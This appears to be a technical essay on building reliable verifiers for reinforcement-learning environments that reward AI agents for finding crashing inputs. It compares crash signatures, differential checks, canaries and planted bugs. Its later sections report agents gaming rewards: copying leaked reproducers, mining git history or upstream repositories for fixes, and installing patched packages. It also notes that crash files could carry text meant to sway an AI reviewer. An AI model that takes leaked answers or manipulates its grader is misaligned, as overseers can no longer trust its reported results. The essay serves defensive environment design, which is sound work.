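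The audit can't show how often a matching crash is off-target, because it automatically counted all 782 matches as hits. Any off-target crash with the same type and the same three frames would be among them, so the 89 off-target passes it reported may be an undercount.

A mismatch alone is weak evidence of a wrong answer. Of the 494 differential passes reviewed, 82% were judged to be the right bug, compared with only 14% of the 144 reviewed files that crashed both versions. When the signature doesn't settle whether a file triggers the right bug, the differential result provides much of the evidence.

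### One bug with several signatures

For a simple overflow like the one in `decode_row`, the first illegal access is right next to the missing check, and nearly every file that triggers the bug gives the same signature. Matching becomes less reliable when the mistake leaves behind a bad pointer, length or value that other code uses later.

*Igor* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from PHP. A bug makes a pointer refer to an illegal address, and a format field in the input file determines how the code then reads through that pointer. The program crashes in `get16u` for one format and in `get32u` for others. Under Xiaomi's rule, the agent could change this field, which has nothing to do with the bug, until the crash landed in the named function.

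In other cases, the agent has less control. In one CyberGym task on mruby, a small implementation of the Ruby language, joining strings can re-enter the interpreter and cause it to move its table of active calls while an outer call still has a pointer to the old table. GLM-5.3's crash appeared in a different function from the reference crash, but the review traced both to that stale pointer.

Uninitialised memory is similar, because MSan reports where a program uses a value, not where it should have set it. In another task, GLM-5.3's crash and the reference crash occurred in different places, but both came from a single allocation made through `av_buffer_alloc`, a function in the FFmpeg media library. The review counted this as a hit because the two crashes shared uninitialised state. Sharing only the allocation function would not have been enough, because most of a program's buffers may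 come from it.

The same bug can also produce different crash types. In the CyberGym task whose stored report is an out-of-memory error, the stored length of $-2^{31}$ becomes a request for 2 GiB on a 32-bit build. GLM-5.3's file used a different negative length, so ASan instead reported a negative size passed to a copy function. Xiaomi's rule would reject that file if it took the expected crash type from the stored report.

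Jiang and colleagues cite a finding that about 80% of root causes are on the call stack at the time of the crash. For the other 20% or so, the signature would not include the faulty function at any value of $k$.

### Two bugs with one signature

The image library has a third defect that shows the opposite error. The loop in `decode_row` checks that at least one byte of input is left, then reads two, a count and a value. Suppose `next_byte` is a macro, which the compiler pastes into `decode_row`, and that it doesn't check for the end of the file. If an image stops right after a count, the second read goes past the end of the input buffer. ASan then reports a heap-buffer-overflow in `decode_row`, which is the crash type and location the task specifies.

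An agent could trigger this crash by accident, since a truncated file is one of the first things a tester tries. The file would still need a valid checksum, but the agent would not need to understand the missing length check. Xiaomi's rule would give it the full reward.

Recording whether the access was a read or a write would distinguish the two crashes, because the truncated file causes a read and the overlong run causes a write. The differential check would also catch the truncated file, which crashes the fixed build too because the added length check runs after both reads.

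Jiang and colleagues show a related case in which two functions each overflow a buffer through a call to `memcpy` and so crash at the same location. Dropping runtime frames separates the two bugs because the calling functions have different names. This stops working when a project routes its copies through its own helper function, because the helper becomes the top project frame for every bad copy and $k = 1$ merges them all. A designer can check for this before training by counting how many stored reproducers from the same project share a signature.

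### How large were the errors when someone measured them?

Klees and colleagues tested stack signatures against known fixes for `cxxfilt`, a tool that turns encoded C++ names back into readable ones. They built 812 versions of the program, one for each relevant commit, and ran 57,142 crashing inputs from fuzzing on every version. They assigned each input to the commit that stopped it from crashing, and where a commit combined several repairs, they split it by hand. This differential check was much more careful than those benchmarks usually use, and it traced the inputs to nine distinct bugs.

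The signature was the top three stack entries from ASan. Across the nine bugs it produced 595 different signatures, or about 66 for each real bug. The errors were uneven:

| Bug | Crashing inputs | Signatures | Signatures shared with other bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 31,103 | 362 | 19 |
| D | 12,672 | 159 | 40 |
| H | 568 | 1 | 0 |
| G | 2 | 2 | 2 |

A signature rule would work perfectly for bug H. A task built on bug B would use one of that bug's 362 signatures as its reference and refuse correct files that produce any other. Klees and colleagues don't report how the 31,103 inputs are spread over those signatures, so the number of correct files refused can't be worked out from their paper. A task built on bug G would use a signature that another bug also produces, so the verifier could reward a crash from the wrong bug. About 16% of all signatures belonged to more than one bug.

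These numbers come from one program, and Klees and colleagues leave open whether other programs behave the same way. The technique they describe also keeps the source location of each frame, which makes it finer-grained than the function names that Ding and Wu compare. I would expect fewer stray signatures from agents, because a fuzzer generates thousands of random variations on a crash, while an agent usually constructs one file on purpose. Still, as in the audit, signatures split one bug into several much more often than they merge different bugs.

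### Three ways to combine the checks

A designer can rely on the signature alone, require both a signature match and a differential pass, or accept matches immediately and send mismatches to a root-cause review. The table compares these options on the 1,207 GLM-5.3 files that the audit judged to hit the reference bug, with $k = 3$.

| Rule | Correct files refused | Wrong files accepted | Extra work per file | Same verdict each time? |
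|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature only | 405 to 425 (about 34%) | Any that share the signature | None | Yes, for a stable crash |
| Signature and differential check | 425 (35%) | Only those that share the signature and vanish with the patch | Runs on the fixed build | Yes, for a stable crash |
| Signature, then review of mismatches | Unknown | Any that share the signature, plus the reviewer's mistakes | A model reads the code for up to 44% of crashing files | No |

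The range in the top row comes from the 20 on-target files that crashed both versions. Ding and Wu sent these to review regardless of whether their signatures matched. The bottom row has no error count because the audit's verdicts came from this same procedure, so there are no independent verdicts to score it against.

Requiring both the signature match and the differential check rejects few more files than the signature rule alone, and it closes holes like the truncated image. It also brings back the errors caused by faults in the fixed build. On the rawspeed task, GLM-5.3's file crashed at the reference location, so a signature rule alone would probably have accepted it, but requiring both checks would have rejected it because the patch was incomplete. The signature check correctly rejects the HarfBuzz font that passed the differential check through an unrelated repair, because the font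 crashes in the parser for a different table.

Review accepts the correct files that the other two reject, but it takes more compute and is less consistent. If Xiaomi's roughly 1,000 bug-finding rollouts per step crashed their targets and needed review as often as GLM-5.3's files did, each step would need about 420 reviews, each of which involves reading through a large codebase.

No one has published a repeatability figure for such reviews. As a rough guide, the same model labelled the task materials twice, and the two rounds agreed on 92.9% of tasks. If reviews were equally repeatable and the errors independent, each verdict would flip about 3.7% of the time, and a group where all 16 rollouts submitted the same correct file would have about a 45% chance of at least one refusal. In practice, the disagreements would probably be concentrated in the difficult tasks, so most groups would be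 unaffected and a few would be very noisy. The review also never returned "insufficient evidence" for any of the 638 crashes it examined, although that answer was available, which is slightly worrying.

A bug finder may try to manipulate the model that judges its crashes. Ding and Wu's reviewer received the full execution reports, so a bug finder could use an image comment, repeated in an error message, to claim that the crash has the same cause as the reference. The reviewer should therefore see only the sanitizer's own report file and the source code, not the program's output.

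Most of these problems shrink if the review happens before training. The designer collects crashing files from trial rollouts, groups them by signature, and has a model and then a person decide which signatures belong to the reference bug. During training, the verifier looks up the signature in the task's list:

- A signature on the accepted list earns 1.
- A signature on the rejected list earns 0.
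- An unknown signature gives no verdict. The rollout drops out of the update, and the signature goes into the queue for review.

Checking crashes against a list of signatures always gives the same file the same answer, and no model call delays the reward. A wrong entry on the list repeats its error in every rollout, but a person can check a few dozen signatures per task far more easily than thousands of transcripts. The task text can still name the function from the reference report, as long as it says that other crashes from the same cause also count.

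ClusterFuzz classifies a crash as reliably reproducible only if the program crashes with the same crash state each time. A verifier that replays a file three times should count the crashes and compare their signatures. If a stale pointer causes crashes in different functions on different runs, the file should earn the reward only if every signature is on the accepted list.

The list doesn't help with the truncated image, whose signature matches the right one at any $k$ because the two crashes have the same callers. Adding the access direction or a narrow fixed build rules out that file. But if a second missing check in `decode_row` also caused a write, and the fix for the first happened to stop it too, neither the report nor the exit codes would distinguish the two bugs.

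## Can planted bugs and built-in bug markers replace crash detection?

A canary records when the exact condition for a specific bug becomes true, so the verifier doesn't have to infer the likely defect from a crash, as it does with crash signatures and patched builds. But the designer has to know the bug well enough to write that condition in code, which is easiest when somebody planted the bug.

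### A canary for the row decoder

Hazimeh, Herrera and Payer (2020), in *Magma*, built a fuzzing benchmark with a canary for each of its 118 bugs. Simplified and moved to the image library, their canary looks like this:

```c
void canary(int id, bool condition) {
    record[id].reached   += !faulty;
    record[id].triggered += condition & !faulty;
    faulty |= condition;
}

/* row.c, inside the loop of decode_row */
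uint8_t count = next_byte(in), value = next_byte(in);
canary(1, count > width - out);       /* true when the run does not fit */
for (int i = 0; i < count; i++)
    row[out++] = value;
```

The `record` array is in memory that the verifier can read after the target crashes. An ordinary image reaches the canary at every run of pixels but never triggers it. A run of 20 pixels in a 16-pixel row triggers it, and ASan stops the program at the 17th write. Hazimeh and colleagues call that last step detection and distinguish it from triggering because an input can trigger a bug without any visible error.

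The `faulty` flag switches off every canary after one has triggered, because a program that has corrupted its own memory can do things its source code doesn't allow. In an example from Magma, a program copies a string into a 16-byte buffer next to the string's stored length. The terminating zero of a 16-character string overwrites the length, and the program then divides by that length. Without the flag, the overflow would also count as a division-by-zero bug.

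A canary can separate two bugs that look identical from outside. Suppose the image format also has a literal mode, in which a count of zero means the second byte gives the number of unrepeated pixels that follow. `decode_row` copies these pixels without checking the length, so it now contains two different overflows. The developers fix both by reserving 255 spare bytes for every row, which leaves room for the longest run or copy.

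| Submitted file | Same crash type and function as the reference? | Crash gone in the fixed build? | Canary 1 triggered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run of 20 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Literal copy of 20 pixels | Yes | Yes | No |
| File that ends right after a count | Yes | No | No |

The signature and the differential check both accept the literal copy. The canary doesn't trigger, because `count` is zero in literal mode. On the truncated file, ASan stops the program as it reads `value`, one line before the canary.

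The same method works for a bug that crashes in many places. For the stale pointer in mruby, the canary would record that the interpreter moved its table of calls while an outer call still held the old address, regardless of which function later crashes. That canary is harder to write because the program doesn't track which calls hold the address, so the designer has to add a variable that does. In Magma, 34% of the fixes spanned more than one block of code.

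Canaries also detect bugs that never cause a crash. One of Magma's bugs makes the image library libpng report two different sizes for the same colour table. No sanitizer reports this, because the program breaks no memory rule.

A canary detects a bug reliably only if its condition is correct. A designer who copied the incomplete length check from the developers' fix would write `count > width`, and the canary would miss a file with two runs of 12.

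### How Magma puts old bugs back

Magma's bugs are real ones that developers had already fixed. Hazimeh and colleagues took current versions of seven widely used programs and libraries, including OpenSSL and SQLite, and undid old fixes in them. They call this forward-porting. For each bug they:

1. read the bug report and found the commits that fixed it;
2. worked out which changes to undo, since one commit can contain several fixes and one fix can spread over several commits;
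3. wrote the trigger condition as a single true-or-false expression;
4. put the faulty code and its canary into the current source.

The current version contains all the other known fixes, so it should have fewer off-target crashes than the release in which the bug first appeared, but later changes to the program may have made the old bug impossible to trigger. When Hazimeh and colleagues published the benchmark, only 45% of the bugs had an input shown to trigger them. A bug without one makes a poor training task, because every rollout might score zero however good the agent is.

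Forward-porting takes a lot of work. Hazimeh and colleagues did it by hand because they expected automation to produce fewer and worse bugs. Two undergraduates without security experience added more than 60 bugs in a semester. The ported bugs also need maintenance. In *The Impact of Magma*, Hazimeh, Herrera and colleagues (2026) report that 57 of 138 bugs no longer applied to newer versions of the programs. They repaired most of these and gave up on 11.

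A training environment can avoid that upkeep because it pins each target at one version anyway, so the designer can put a canary directly into the historical release. For the thousands of OSS-Fuzz bugs in ARVO, a language model could draft the canary conditions, and a replay could check that each bug's stored reproducer triggers the canary and the project's sample files don't. Someone would still have to read the drafts, because a wrong condition can pass both tests. For example, `count > width` passes if the stored reproducer is a single run of 20.

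### Planting bugs automatically

Dolan-Gavitt, Hulin and colleagues spent about six months collecting only 14 well-documented historical bugs before turning to automation in *LAVA* (2016). Their tool, LAVA, runs a program on a sample input and tracks where each input byte goes. It looks for bytes that the program copies almost unchanged and never uses to decide a branch, because changing them doesn't change the program's path. It then adds the copied value to a later memory operation, but only if the value equals a fixed "magic" number.

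In the image library, four bytes in the middle of the comment would qualify. If the program saves them in a variable called `tag`, the plant in the row decoder could be this:

```c
row[out++ + (tag == 0x6c617661) * tag] = value;
```

For any other comment, the product is zero and the decoder works normally. When the four bytes match, the write lands about 1.8 GB past the row. Each bug the tool plants has a known trigger, and the tool takes about 15 seconds to add an overflow to `file`, a program of 13,000 lines.

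According to NYU Tandon's *Building a Better Computer Bug Finder*, many popular tools detected only 2% of the bugs planted by LAVA. Tools suited to LAVA's bug pattern did far better. Hazimeh and colleagues ran seven fuzzers on LAVA-M, a set of four programs containing 2,265 LAVA bugs, 2,136 of them in a small utility called `who`. In `who`, AFL++ found 819 bugs and honggfuzz found 750, while the other five fuzzers found one each. They attributed the gap to features for guessing magic values. They also calculated that only 5.3% of the `who` binary still did the program's original work.

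These results raise a concern for crash-rewarded environments. A language model can search the source for an odd constant and copy it into the comment without having to guess the number. It would still need a valid checksum to reach the row decoder, but it wouldn't have to reason about row lengths. If every task had a LAVA bug, training would reinforce searching for constants.

In *FixReverter*, Zhang, Patterson and colleagues (2022) plant bugs by removing protective code. They studied 814 entries in CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, and found 170 whose fixes followed one of three patterns. In 155 of these, the fix added a check that exits the function or loop early when a value is unsafe. Their tool finds code that resembles such a fix, uses static analysis to confirm that the value flows into a later memory access, and deletes the check. It also logs each time the deleted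 condition would have been true, so the log serves as a canary.

The complete length check in the image library, `if (count > width - out) return ERR_ROW;`, has this form. Deleting it restores the original overflow, and the log triggers whenever a run doesn't fit.

FixReverter planted nearly 8,000 bugs in ten programs, and five fuzzers between them triggered 219 individually. Nobody knows how many of the rest can be triggered, because the static analysis also selects places where no input can cause a crash. The fuzzers found another 221 crashes that needed two or more planted bugs at once. For training, planting one bug in each build is simpler, though it requires more builds.

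### Plants for competitions and training runs

For the AI Cyber Challenge, DARPA's organisers planted bugs by hand in real projects. They designed the bugs to mimic real vulnerabilities and sometimes added new features as well. Competitors didn't know which projects to expect or how many bugs each contained. In one type of task, the system also received a proposed change to the source and had to find bugs that could crash the harness only after that change.

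Planted bugs are attractive for rewards because the original program can serve as the fixed build, and it differs from the vulnerable build only by the planted change. If an input reliably crashes the vulnerable build but not the original, the crash must depend on that change. When the change is a single edited line, comparing the two builds therefore identifies the bug about as well as a canary does, without leaving a marker in the code. Canaries are still useful for historical bugs with messy fixes and for bugs that don't crash.

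*CyberForge* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) builds training data this way, using language-model agents to plant the bugs. One of its two systems selects functions that an existing OSS-Fuzz harness can reach and has an agent weaken a single safety check there, without adding a branch or editing a second file. The other looks for places that resemble past vulnerabilities. Both systems keep a planted bug only if the changed project passes all its unit tests and some input triggers the bug in the changed build but not in the original.

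Only 1,034 of 16,172 attempts (6.4%) met these conditions. In a trial of the second system, a single-pass agent produced code that compiled and passed the tests in 68.2% of attempts, but none of those attempts yielded a validated bug. The full workflow, which adds retries and an analysis of how input data flows to the planted code, yielded a validated bug in 7.5% of attempts.

The most common failure was an input that never triggered the planted bug. The pipeline discards any bug that neither the planting agent nor a fuzzer can trigger, whether triggering it is impossible or just hard. This probably limits how difficult the tasks can be, because the remaining tasks are those that an agent could solve while knowing where the bug was, or that a fuzzer could solve from good starting files.

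Other recent projects plant bugs to train agents in software repair. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025), one agent plants a bug and weakens the tests that would expose it, and a solver agent then tries to repair the program. Failed repairs become new bugs for further attempts. Lbath and colleagues leave the tests unchanged and require that they fail to detect the bug, which is closer to how real vulnerabilities survive.

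### Keeping markers and plants out of sight

An agent that can read a canary can find the bug with a quick text search. The line `canary(1, count > width - out)` gives both the bug's location and the condition for triggering it.

Hazimeh and colleagues designed their canary to be hidden from a fuzzer that measures which branches of the code it has covered. An `if` statement would add an unexplored branch for the fuzzer to work towards, so they wrote the canary as arithmetic and memory writes that run every time. This does not hide it from a language model that reads the source or lists the functions in a compiled program.

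The safe arrangement uses two builds. The agent gets source code without canaries and a binary compiled from it. The verifier keeps a second build with canaries, and nothing from it enters the agent's workspace. Hazimeh and colleagues considered using two builds but decided against it because a fuzzer would have to keep both running in step. A verifier replays only one file, so it can run the builds one after the other. The plain build determines whether the file crashes the program, because the agent tested against that build, and the canary build determines which bug caused the crash. The canary code can change how the compiler lays out the program, so the designer should check that the stored reproducer crashes both builds.

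The record also needs protection, because it sits inside a process whose memory the submitted file is designed to corrupt. If the canary build also has ASan, the program normally stops at the first bad write, before the file can alter the record. A build without ASan lacks this safeguard.

Feedback and bug labels can both leak information that the build hides. If the submission script printed "bug 1 reached", an agent could vary its files until the message appeared and so learn which part of the code matters. In Magma, the label AAH001 stands for a bug with a public CVE number, which anyone can look up to find the fix. Random labels avoid this if only the verifier has the list that explains them.

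Planting a bug leaves traces even when the code has no canary. In 1,025 of the 1,034 CyberForge tasks, planting the bug changed a single file. If that file has a newer modification time than the other files, one shell command finds it. The designer can reset the times, delete the version history and block access to the public release, but a model that remembers the source of a popular library might still notice the altered line.

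An agent can also learn the planter's style over many tasks, which file permissions can't prevent. The harm depends on the style. An agent trained on LAVA bugs would learn to look for strange constants, which is useless on real software. Training on deleted checks would instead teach it to look for functions that lack a check their neighbours have, which is a sensible way to audit real code. *Large-Scale Automated Vulnerability Addition and the Search for Truth* (2016) proposes planting fresh sets of bugs on demand, so that developers of bug finders always face unknown ones. This stops an agent from memorising particular bugs, but bugs made by one tool still share a style. Mixing several planting methods with historical bugs makes any one style less useful to learn.

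### Should reaching a bug earn part of the reward?

A canary records reaching a bug separately from triggering it, so a designer can reward partial progress. Suppose triggering the overflow earns 1 and only reaching the row decoder earns 0.2. If 4 of 16 rollouts get an image past the checksum and into the row decoder, but none triggers the overflow, the average reward is 0.05. Those four get an advantage of +0.15 and the other twelve get −0.05. If only crashes earned a reward, all 16 would get 0 and the policy would learn nothing from this group.

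But an agent can usually reach a bug without having found it. Any valid image reaches the row decoder, so the agent can submit a sample picture from the library's test folder and earn the 0.2 reward. Magma's results suggest this would be common. When Hazimeh and colleagues ran three fuzzers for 24 hours on the updated benchmark, they reached 91% of the 57 bugs carried over from older versions and triggered 34%. In the original tests, one OpenSSL bug took ten seconds to reach and up to 20 hours to trigger.

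The sample picture can even pay better than an honest attempt. Suppose an agent that builds its own overlong run triggers the bug with probability $p$ and reaches it without triggering with probability $q$. Otherwise it gets the checksum wrong and earns nothing. With a partial reward of $r$, the attempt earns $p + qr$ on average and the sample picture earns $r$, so the attempt is worth making only if

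$$r < \frac{p}{1-q}$$

With $p = 10\%$ and $q = 40\%$, the limit is about 0.17, so a partial reward of 0.2 would teach the agent to submit the sample picture. If the policy triggers the bug in only 1% of its attempts, the limit drops below 0.02. A safe partial reward is therefore hardest to set for deep bugs, where it is most needed.

One remedy is to run the project's sample files and test inputs through the canary build before training. If any of them reaches the marker, reaching it earns nothing in that task. This limits the partial reward to markers that ordinary files don't reach, which are harder to get to.

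Another idea is to reward the agent for getting close to the trigger condition. In the row decoder, a run of 11 with 12 bytes left is closer than a run of 2, and lengthening it leads to the overflow. Other conditions can't be approached step by step like this. For an 8-bit colour image, libpng calculates a row's size as three times the width plus one, in 32-bit arithmetic. A width of 1,431,655,765 makes this exactly $2^{32}$, which wraps round to zero, and the program then divides by it. A width one pixel smaller causes no error. Only three of the seven fuzzers in the Magma study triggered this bug, but an agent that reads the code can find the width with a line of algebra. Rewarding nearby widths would encourage guessing on a task that should teach the algebra.

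### Bugs that nobody planted

A program with a planted bug usually contains other bugs too. Brumley's team won DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge, an earlier contest between automated hacking systems. He reports that half of the contest's hand-made programs contained vulnerabilities the organisers didn't know about, although by his figure they had spent $60 million designing the contest. In the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, whose scoring algorithm he says he designed, the competing systems found 18 bugs that nobody had planted.

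From this, Brumley concludes that nobody can reliably build a program with exactly one bug. He has a commercial interest in this conclusion, since he says he supplies AI developers with up to 10,000 training environments a month from a pipeline that searches open-source software for real vulnerabilities. Still, the Cyber Grand Challenge programs were small and simple compared with ordinary software. If experts left unknown bugs in half of those, a project of several hundred thousand lines almost certainly contains other bugs besides the planted one.

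A canary or a narrow differential check stops these unplanned bugs from earning the reward, so an agent that finds a real, unknown vulnerability scores zero. If 5 of 16 rollouts in a group trigger the planted bug, 2 find a real unplanned one and 9 find nothing, the 11 that miss the planted bug all get an advantage of −0.31. The update then discourages the two discoveries as strongly as the nine failures, even though developers want the finished system to find unknown bugs.

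DARPA dealt with this by giving credit for any unplanned bug that caused a crash through the harness. It finalised the list of bugs after the round, using the competitors' submissions and the organisers' own inputs and patches. A training run can't wait until the end for this list. Hazimeh and colleagues leave crashes from unplanned bugs out of their results, study them by hand and add the newly understood bugs to the benchmark. The equivalent in training is to treat such a crash like an unknown signature and give no verdict until someone has reviewed it.

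Designers can also remove some of the unplanned bugs by fuzzing the original program for a few days before planting any. Every crash at that stage comes from an unplanned bug, and repairing that bug in both builds keeps it from distracting the agent later. Fuzzing mostly catches shallow bugs, which are also the ones an agent is most likely to find by chance.

### Do planted bugs prepare an agent for real ones?

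The evidence on transfer is encouraging but indirect. Lbath and colleagues compared their plants with real vulnerabilities by measuring how the edits are spread across functions. The gap between planted and real bugs (0.165 on a scale from 0 to 1) was slightly smaller than the gap between two collections of real ones (0.190). This shows the plants are about as local as real bugs, but not whether they are as hard to find or require the same kind of reasoning.

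They also tested transfer directly by fine-tuning three open models on successful transcripts from their planted tasks. On SEC-bench, a set of real C and C++ vulnerabilities, the models' patch success rates rose by 3.3 to 14.7 percentage points, with the largest model going from 58.0% to 72.7%. The models also improved on vulnerabilities in Go, JavaScript and Python, which the planted tasks didn't include.

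Some of that gain came from better working habits. The medium-sized model tested its own edits in 20.7% of tasks before fine-tuning and 82.7% afterwards, while its success rate on the tasks where it tested hardly changed. The models also learned to repair bugs by imitating successful transcripts, rather than learning to look for bugs from a reward.

*BugPilot* (2025) found that unintended bugs were more efficient training data for software repair than deliberate ones, in both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. This raises a doubt about deliberate planting in general. Its method has agents add features to a codebase and keeps the versions in which they break something by accident. A designer could try the same with memory errors by asking an agent to add a new compression mode to the image library and then fuzzing the result. The bugs would be more natural, but nobody would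 know in advance what triggers them, so someone would have to write the canaries afterwards.

Reinforcement learning on planted bugs can at least change how an agent works. *BuggyMLE* (2026) uses machine-learning projects with planted bugs. In one example, an untrained model facing ten bugs kept rewriting the main script and never touched the faulty modules. It bypassed one bug by accident and fixed none. In another project with five bugs, the trained model traced and repaired all five. These are selected transcripts and the task is again repair, so they are weak evidence of how often training has this effect on a bug finder.

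A direct test would be to train one copy of a bug finder on planted bugs and another on historical ones, then compare them on real vulnerabilities that neither had seen. None of these projects ran that comparison for crash-finding. Until someone does, historical bugs are the safer main source of training data, with canaries added where their fixes are unreliable. Planted bugs can supplement them for projects and bug types that OSS-Fuzz covers poorly.

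## What if the agent already has the crashing input?

The stored reproducer of a historical bug is already a correct answer. Suppose an agent working on the image library finds `overlong_run.img` in a test folder, copies it to `/answer` and stops. The file crashes the untouched build in all three replays, with a heap-buffer-overflow in `decode_row`. The fixed build reads it without crashing, and the canary triggers.

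Execution checks can't catch a copy of the reference crashing input, because the designer used the same file to set them up. The reference signature comes from the crash report that file produces, and the designer would have dropped the task if the file had failed the differential check. A verifier that rejected the file would reject the one input known to be correct, and the copy is useless for training only because of where the agent got it.

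The agent may already have the crashing input because it was leaked or because the model memorised it. A leaked reproducer is one the agent can reach during the rollout, in its workspace or on the internet. A memorised reproducer is in the model's weights, because the training data contained the file or a detailed enough account of it. The two need different remedies. Removing leaked files and blocking network access doesn't stop the agent from writing out a file the model memorised. Using bugs too recent for the model to have memorised avoids that problem, but their public reports may include the reproducer.

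### Where leaked reproducers sit

| Place | What the agent can find there | Cleanup |
|---|---|---|
| The image used to reproduce the bug | The stored reproducer, crash logs, files from earlier test runs | Build the agent's image separately and copy in only what it needs |
| Test folders and seed files | A regression test for the bug, or an old fuzzing input that happens to trigger it | Run every file on the vulnerable build and delete those that crash it |
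| Version-control history | The later fix and the test that came with it | Delete all commits after the vulnerable one, and every branch or tag that leads to them |
| Build caches and installed packages | A newer, repaired copy of the target | Delete them, but keep the third-party libraries that an offline rebuild needs |
| Bug trackers and code-hosting sites | The report, the reproducer and the fix | Cut the network, or allow only named sites |
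| The agent's own software | Answers that its setup script brings along | List the files that setup adds and check them like the rest |

The easiest mistake is to let the agent work in the container that reproduces the bug. ARVO's containers exist to replay a crash, so they include the input that triggers it. A designer could delete that file, but would also have to find every other trace of the crash. For example, testing the image with a short libFuzzer run can leave a crashing input in the working folder, in a file named `crash-` plus a hash. It is safer to start from an empty image and copy in the source, the harness and the tools. If the designer forgets something, the agent lacks a tool, which is a smaller problem than having the answer.

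When a designer builds a coding task's project with the reference patch applied, the build can leave traces that give away the solution. Xiaomi therefore removes build logs, verifier outputs, leftover patches and the project's own compiled files, and clears caches outside the repository.

Test folders need more care, because sample files are also a legitimate way to learn a format. In the CyberGym transcript where an agent added a null byte to get its crash, it had first found a valid image among the repository's test cases. Deleting every sample would make such tasks artificially hard. Checking out the source at the vulnerable commit already excludes any test that developers added with the fix. However, some build scripts download fuzzing seeds from a separate repository, whose current version may contain the reproducer.

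Leaked answers are easier to detect in crash tasks than in coding tasks, because a designer can run the target program on a file and see whether it crashes. The median CyberGym codebase has 1,117 files, so at one second each, the harness could try them all in under 20 minutes. This scan would miss inputs inside archives, inputs that a test stores as a text string or a C array, and files that would cause a crash after a one-byte change.

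Version-control history is a common leak in coding benchmarks. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes agents at Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools, searching the repository's stored history for the future commit that fixed the bug and copying its changes. Jain's remedy replaces the history with a single commit before the agent starts and restores the original only for scoring. Xiaomi keeps the history up to the vulnerable commit. For bug finding, Xiaomi's version seems better, because old commits can show when someone removed a check, and human bug hunters read them for that reason. However, the designer has to delete the later commits' data as well as the branches and tags that point to them, because `git show` can print a commit that no branch points to.

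An installed copy of the target can also leak information. In one of Jain's cases, the task concerned a bug in jq, a command-line tool for JSON data, but the image contained a version of jq from after the fix. The bug didn't reproduce, so the agent concluded that somebody had already solved it and started looking for the fix. In a crash-rewarded environment, the agent can also use a repaired copy of the library as the fixed build and run the differential check itself.

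The last row of the table comes from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. Its organisers found answers in the software around the model. One company had stored encrypted solutions in its agent's program file. Another uploaded the test folder of every task during setup, and said this was an accidental result of how it had adapted its own code. In a training run, the designer usually controls this software, so the leaks to look for are accidental ones.

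### How often agents use a leaked answer

The best measurement of agents using leaked answers during training comes from a coding task rather than crash finding. *Maco-RL* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trained 27-billion-parameter models on several kinds of task at once. In one, CodeWorld, the agent adds a feature to an existing project. Copies of the finished code were in a build folder, in packaged releases and in a package manager's cache. In one early run, agents used exposed reference code in 12.33% of all CodeWorld rollouts and in 42.84% of those that earned a positive reward.

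Together, the two figures show how well the shortcut paid. If $p$ is the share of rollouts that earned a reward, it cancels out of the comparison:

$$\frac{P(\text{reward}\mid\text{leak})}{P(\text{reward}\mid\text{no leak})} = \frac{0.4284\,p\,/\,0.1233}{0.5716\,p\,/\,0.8767} \approx 5.3$$

A rollout that used leaked code was about five times as likely to earn a reward as one that didn't, though part of the gap may come from differences between tasks. Honest success was also rare. In a screening with eight attempts per task, about 83% of the CodeWorld tasks had no successes. When honest rewards are this scarce, even a modest rate of copying accounts for a large share of the rewards the policy learns from.

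Common training methods can make this worse. To use computing power well, Zhang and colleagues sample tasks according to their recent success rate, giving the most weight to tasks with a 25% rate because the policy is just learning to solve them. A task in which two of eight rollouts succeed by finding a leaked file has that rate. Once all eight copy the file, the weight falls to about 1% of its peak, but by then the policy has learned to look for files. Xiaomi reduces the reward for successful rollouts that are much longer than the others in their group. Copying is quick, so a few copied answers would make the honest rollouts look too long by comparison.

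In Xiaomi's own coding environments, agents mostly looked for answers outside the container. Besides the agent that installed a newer pytest, Xiaomi describes one that downloaded the current version of a source file in Astropy, an astronomy library, and another that cloned the latest Matplotlib, a plotting library, to read the repaired code. A fourth read the change history of a bug ticket for the web framework Django. A fifth listed the releases of Sphinx, a documentation tool, after reasoning that the issue was "likely fixed in later versions". Each case comes from a single rollout, so they show what agents try but not how often.

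Jain reports that an AI model audited 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark built from past software fixes, and judged that 63% of the successful ones had retrieved the fix. When Cursor sealed the code history and restricted network access, Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

The two results together are more worrying for training than for benchmarking. Retrieved fixes accounted for about 55 points of the original score (63% of 87.1), but sealing the environment lowered it by only 14. If the audit is right, the model could have solved roughly three-quarters of those tasks itself and still looked up the answer. The leak inflates the benchmark score by 14 points, but in training it would reward retrieval in 63% of successes, including many where the agent didn't need it.

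Older models did this much less. Jain found a drop of under one point for Opus 4.6. In late 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) searched its own evaluation logs for "solution contamination", in which a model obtains information that improperly reveals the answer. It found successes of this kind in 0.1% of logs on SWE-bench Verified and 0.3% on Cybench, a set of security puzzles. CAISI calls these figures lower bounds, and its methods differed from Cursor's, so the 0.1% and 63% figures aren't directly comparable. Still, a low rate in an earlier model gives designers little assurance about newer ones.

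None of these studies measured a crash-rewarded environment. The habit of looking for an existing answer probably carries over, since the agent uses the same tools in both settings. But a leaked fix, which is the answer in a repair task, is a strong hint in a crash task, because the agent still has to construct an input that reaches the bug. A leaked reproducer is easier to use than leaked code. In one of the Maco-RL cases, the agent recovered the target code from a neighbouring folder and had to repair import errors before it worked, whereas copying a reproducer such as an image file takes one command.

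### Cutting off the network

If the container is cleaned, the agent can search elsewhere. Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* reports that the AI developer's agents looked for a project on GitHub after the local copy was cleaned up. In one transcript, the agent tried to clone the Django repository into a temporary folder and search its log for a class name, but the command failed. Poolside tried to block GitHub in the sandbox, but this was hard because the agent's setup and the verifier also needed the site.

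A clean replay avoids much of this difficulty because the verifier runs elsewhere and has its own connections. The designer can finish the setup, then cut the network before the agent starts. The model's traffic needn't pass through the container if the software that calls the model runs outside it.

The main drawback is that agents can't install tools. CAISI found that agents in its evaluations used the internet mostly to install packages. In security tasks they also read documentation and consulted FactorDB, a database of factored numbers that helps with some cryptography puzzles. CAISI now runs its coding evaluations fully offline and lets agents in security evaluations install packages and visit approved sites.

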